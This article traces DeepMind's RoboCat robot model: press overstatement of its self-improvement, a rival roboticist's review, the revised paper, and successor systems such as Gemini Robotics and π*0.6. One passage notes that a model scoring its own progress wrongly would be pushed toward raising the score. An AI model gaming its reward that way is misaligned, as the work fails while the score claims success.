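The press eagerly took up the phrase "self-improving", and some reports greatly overstated RoboCat's independence. The Independent reported in *Google’s DeepMind unveils AI robot that can teach itself without supervision* that the robot had "trained itself to perform 253 tasks". That is the number of tasks in the whole project. Copies of RoboCat practised only eleven of them, each after people had demonstrated it.

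The Independent also wrote that RoboCat steadily improved over an average of 10,000 attempts at a task, although the practising copies did not change during those attempts. The same article credited self-improvement with the move from a two-fingered gripper to a three-fingered hand, but that came from fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Singularity Hub, a technology news site, wrote of "many rounds of self-improvement", whereas the experiments covered one.

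The trade journalist Wessling (2023) gave a better account under a similar headline, *RoboCat AI model teaches itself to perform new tasks*. Wessling listed the five steps of the loop and made clear that the research team collects the demonstrations, fine-tunes the copy and trains the next version. However, Wessling repeated the announcement's misleading claim about the shape-matching puzzle.

Both articles put the number of robot types at four, while the paper puts it at three. The figure of four probably comes from counting the simulated and real versions of the Sawyer and Panda separately and leaving out the KUKA, which supplied no training data for the generalist.

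Google DeepMind's own wording encouraged some of this. In the abstract of both versions of the paper, Bousmalis and colleagues call RoboCat's data generation "a basic building block for an autonomous improvement loop". They write that the existing loop is not autonomous only in the statement on risks, near the end. The claims are compatible, since a building block is not a finished loop, but someone who read only the abstract could easily miss the difference.

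### A rival roboticist's verdict

Eric Jang's *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper* appeared within days of the announcement. Jang had worked on similar projects, and his team at 1X was building a competing model to do every robot task. He called the paper solid and its design choices well suited to larger systems. He thought none of the ideas were really new, but that the field sometimes needed rigorous work more than surprising results.

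The paper's own citations support his point about novelty. RoboCat's transformer came from Gato, its image encoder from work published in 2021, and its use of hindsight goals from work published in 2017. Bousmalis and colleagues also cite a 2019 method, iterated goal-conditioned learning, as similar to their self-improvement step. Their narrower claim is that, to their knowledge, no earlier system had directly supported several real robot bodies with different sensor readings and commands, and that none of the methods they surveyed could fine-tune to a new task and then generate data for its own retraining.

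Jang was most impressed that the team had made so many tasks work on several robots. He called transfer between robots one of the most obvious ideas there is, but said people rarely try it because it is so painful to set up. The project had taken 39 authors about a year. He expected the results to remove some risk from his own team's work, since they answered many of the questions his team was working on, such as how much data a model needs and how much one task helps with another.

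He also saw a practical use for RoboCat's image predictions. Researchers can decode the predicted tokens into pictures, and if the pictures show the wrong task, they have found a fault without running a robot.

### Peer review and the revised paper

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper by Bousmalis and colleagues in December 2023, after peer review on the website OpenReview. The machine learning conference ICLR later listed the paper in its 2025 programme, with the same title and abstract.

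Bousmalis and colleagues made their claims more modest. They replaced "foundation agent" with "generalist agent" in the title and added the sentence on a single iteration and the note on laboratory backgrounds. In the statement on risks, they now described RoboCat's performance as "promising but imperfect". They kept a foundation agent as their long-term aim.

The December version also revised the comparison with single-task vision models. A caption in the June version had called these models "equivalent" to RoboCat, though the full RoboCat had roughly three to six times as many parameters. The December version dropped that word, explained why the vision models were smaller, and added simulated results for a RoboCat closer to them in size. These changes made the comparison more informative and less flattering to RoboCat. The new version also discussed a 2020 project by Dasari and colleagues,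 which had already shown that one model could work across different robots if they all shared the same kinds of observation and action.

The largest change to a reported result was in the success rate for removing wooden shapes after 1,000 demonstrations, which fell from 99% to 82%. The rate after 500 demonstrations stayed at 70%. If the team tested each of the three shapes over its usual 100 episodes, a 17-point difference is too large to be luck, so a correction or a changed test is more likely. The main text doesn't give a reason for the drop or identify which changes reviewers requested.

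### One model for many robots

Google already had another family of robot models when RoboCat appeared. RT-1, from December 2022, took instructions in words, but the two kinds of robot in its training data used the same set of commands. RoboCat could handle different sets of commands but needed an image of the goal. Jang found the two designs very similar and said he would not be surprised if Google soon merged the projects, since it had just combined its AI laboratories.

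After RoboCat, language became more common than goal images for telling robots what to do. Google DeepMind announced RT-2 in July 2023. It had fine-tuned models trained on web images and text to write out robot actions in the same way as words, producing what is now called a vision-language-action model. In October 2023, the Open X-Embodiment collaboration pooled more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot in many laboratories. The models it trained on this data used a common action format, with seven numbers for the movement of the hand and gripper. This made it easier to combine recordings from ordinary arms, but unlike RoboCat's variable number of outputs, the format cannot represent the separate fingers of a hand like the KUKA's.

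Google DeepMind then built robot control into Gemini, its main family of AI models. The first Gemini Robotics model, in 2025, turned language and visual information into robot actions, as The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026) reports. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 1.5, which learned across different types of robot. Gemini Robotics 2 followed on 30 July 2026 and extended control from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body.

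Newer models control a much wider range of robots than RoboCat did. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a particular bin on a low shelf, all from one spoken or written request. The model that controls the humanoid also ties knots with a five-fingered hand that has 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), and packs objects tightly with two-fingered grippers. Parada acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

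With language instructions, an operator can ask a robot to put a watering can in a green bin without supplying a photograph of the result. Words can also describe tasks that a final image cannot. But goal images were easier to obtain for training, because every recording already contained images that could serve as goals in hindsight, whereas a person or another model has to write language instructions. Bousmalis and colleagues regarded the two methods as complementary.

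Adapting to a new robot also seems to take less data than it did in 2023. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a smaller version that runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. RoboCat needed 1,000 demonstrations to control the KUKA hand almost as well as people did. The comparison is rough because Parada gives no success rates for the adapted robots and the tasks differ.

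Version 2.5 came out on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026) presented it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control any type of robot, from tabletop machines to full humanoids, and has "human-level dexterity". In July, Parada had described that level of dexterity as something the team was still working towards. The page includes no measurements to support the claim, so it is hard to say how much had changed since July.

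Gemini Robotics shares people with RoboCat, but it is unclear how much of RoboCat's method they brought with them. The July announcement does not mention RoboCat, and the vision-language-action design of Gemini Robotics is closer to RT-2. But the announcement's acknowledgements list 16 of RoboCat's 39 authors, including Konstantinos Bousmalis and Giulia Vezzani, the first two names on the RoboCat paper. They also list Anthony Brohan and several other RT-1 authors, so Jang was right at least about the people.

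### Robots that learn from their own practice

RoboCat's team chose every task that the robots practised. AutoRT, a Google DeepMind system from January 2024, automated much of that choice. One model described the view from a robot's camera, and a language model suggested tasks to do there. The robots recorded about 77,000 episodes over seven months, most of them under the control of a hand-written program for picking things up. AutoRT was mainly a way to collect varied data. Its designers trained an existing model on some of the recordings as a check, but they did not run repeated rounds of practice and retraining.

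A later project came closer to RoboCat's loop but used a different judge of success. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) took models trained on web-scale data and fine-tuned them on demonstrations. The models learned to copy the actions, as RoboCat did, and also to predict how many steps remained before the task was done. The predictions needed no extra labels, because the remaining steps can be counted from any frame of a successful recording.

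The prediction then serves as a measure of progress. If d is the predicted number of remaining steps, the reward for an action at time t can be written as

$$
r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}
$$

Suppose the model predicts 40 remaining steps before the robot moves a block and 35 afterwards. The action earns a reward of 5. If the robot instead knocks the block away and the prediction rises to 50, the reward is −10. When the prediction falls close to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success. RoboCat's success detectors only detected whether a task was done, while this model's predictions can also distinguish useful movements from harmful ones within an attempt.

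A fleet of robots practised tasks with these rewards under minimal human supervision. The model learned online, changing as practice went on, so its training can't be counted in rounds and compared with RoboCat's single round. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this combination of fine-tuning and practice more sample-efficient than collecting more demonstrations, and attributed the advantage to using it together with web-scale pretraining. This is stronger evidence for practice than RoboCat's experiments provided, because Bousmalis and colleagues never compared practice with extra human data.

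If a model scores its own work and measures its progress wrongly, reinforcement learning will push it towards whatever raises the score. RoboCat was less exposed to this problem because it only imitated recordings.

Ghasemipour and colleagues, none of whom worked on RoboCat, name the reinforcement learning stage of language model training as their inspiration. Their method resembles what Bousmalis and colleagues had proposed for future work, which was to add rewards and let the model learn while interacting with the world, but this similarity is not evidence that the method was based on RoboCat.

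In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence presented π\*0.6, a model that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts, and corrections that people made by taking over when it went wrong. People labelled whether each attempt had succeeded, and a second model learned from those labels to estimate how far the robot was from finishing. Training then favoured actions that brought the robot closer to success. As with RoboCat, the robots collected a batch of attempts before the team retrained the model. The company ran two rounds of this process for folding laundry and assembling boxes. It reported that the trained model more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, a measure that depends on both speed and reliability.

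Google DeepMind now also uses "self-improvement" to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug their successors. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement of this kind had contributed to the company's faster progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). For RoboCat, people did all the research and programming, and the agent's copies contributed recordings of robot arms at work.
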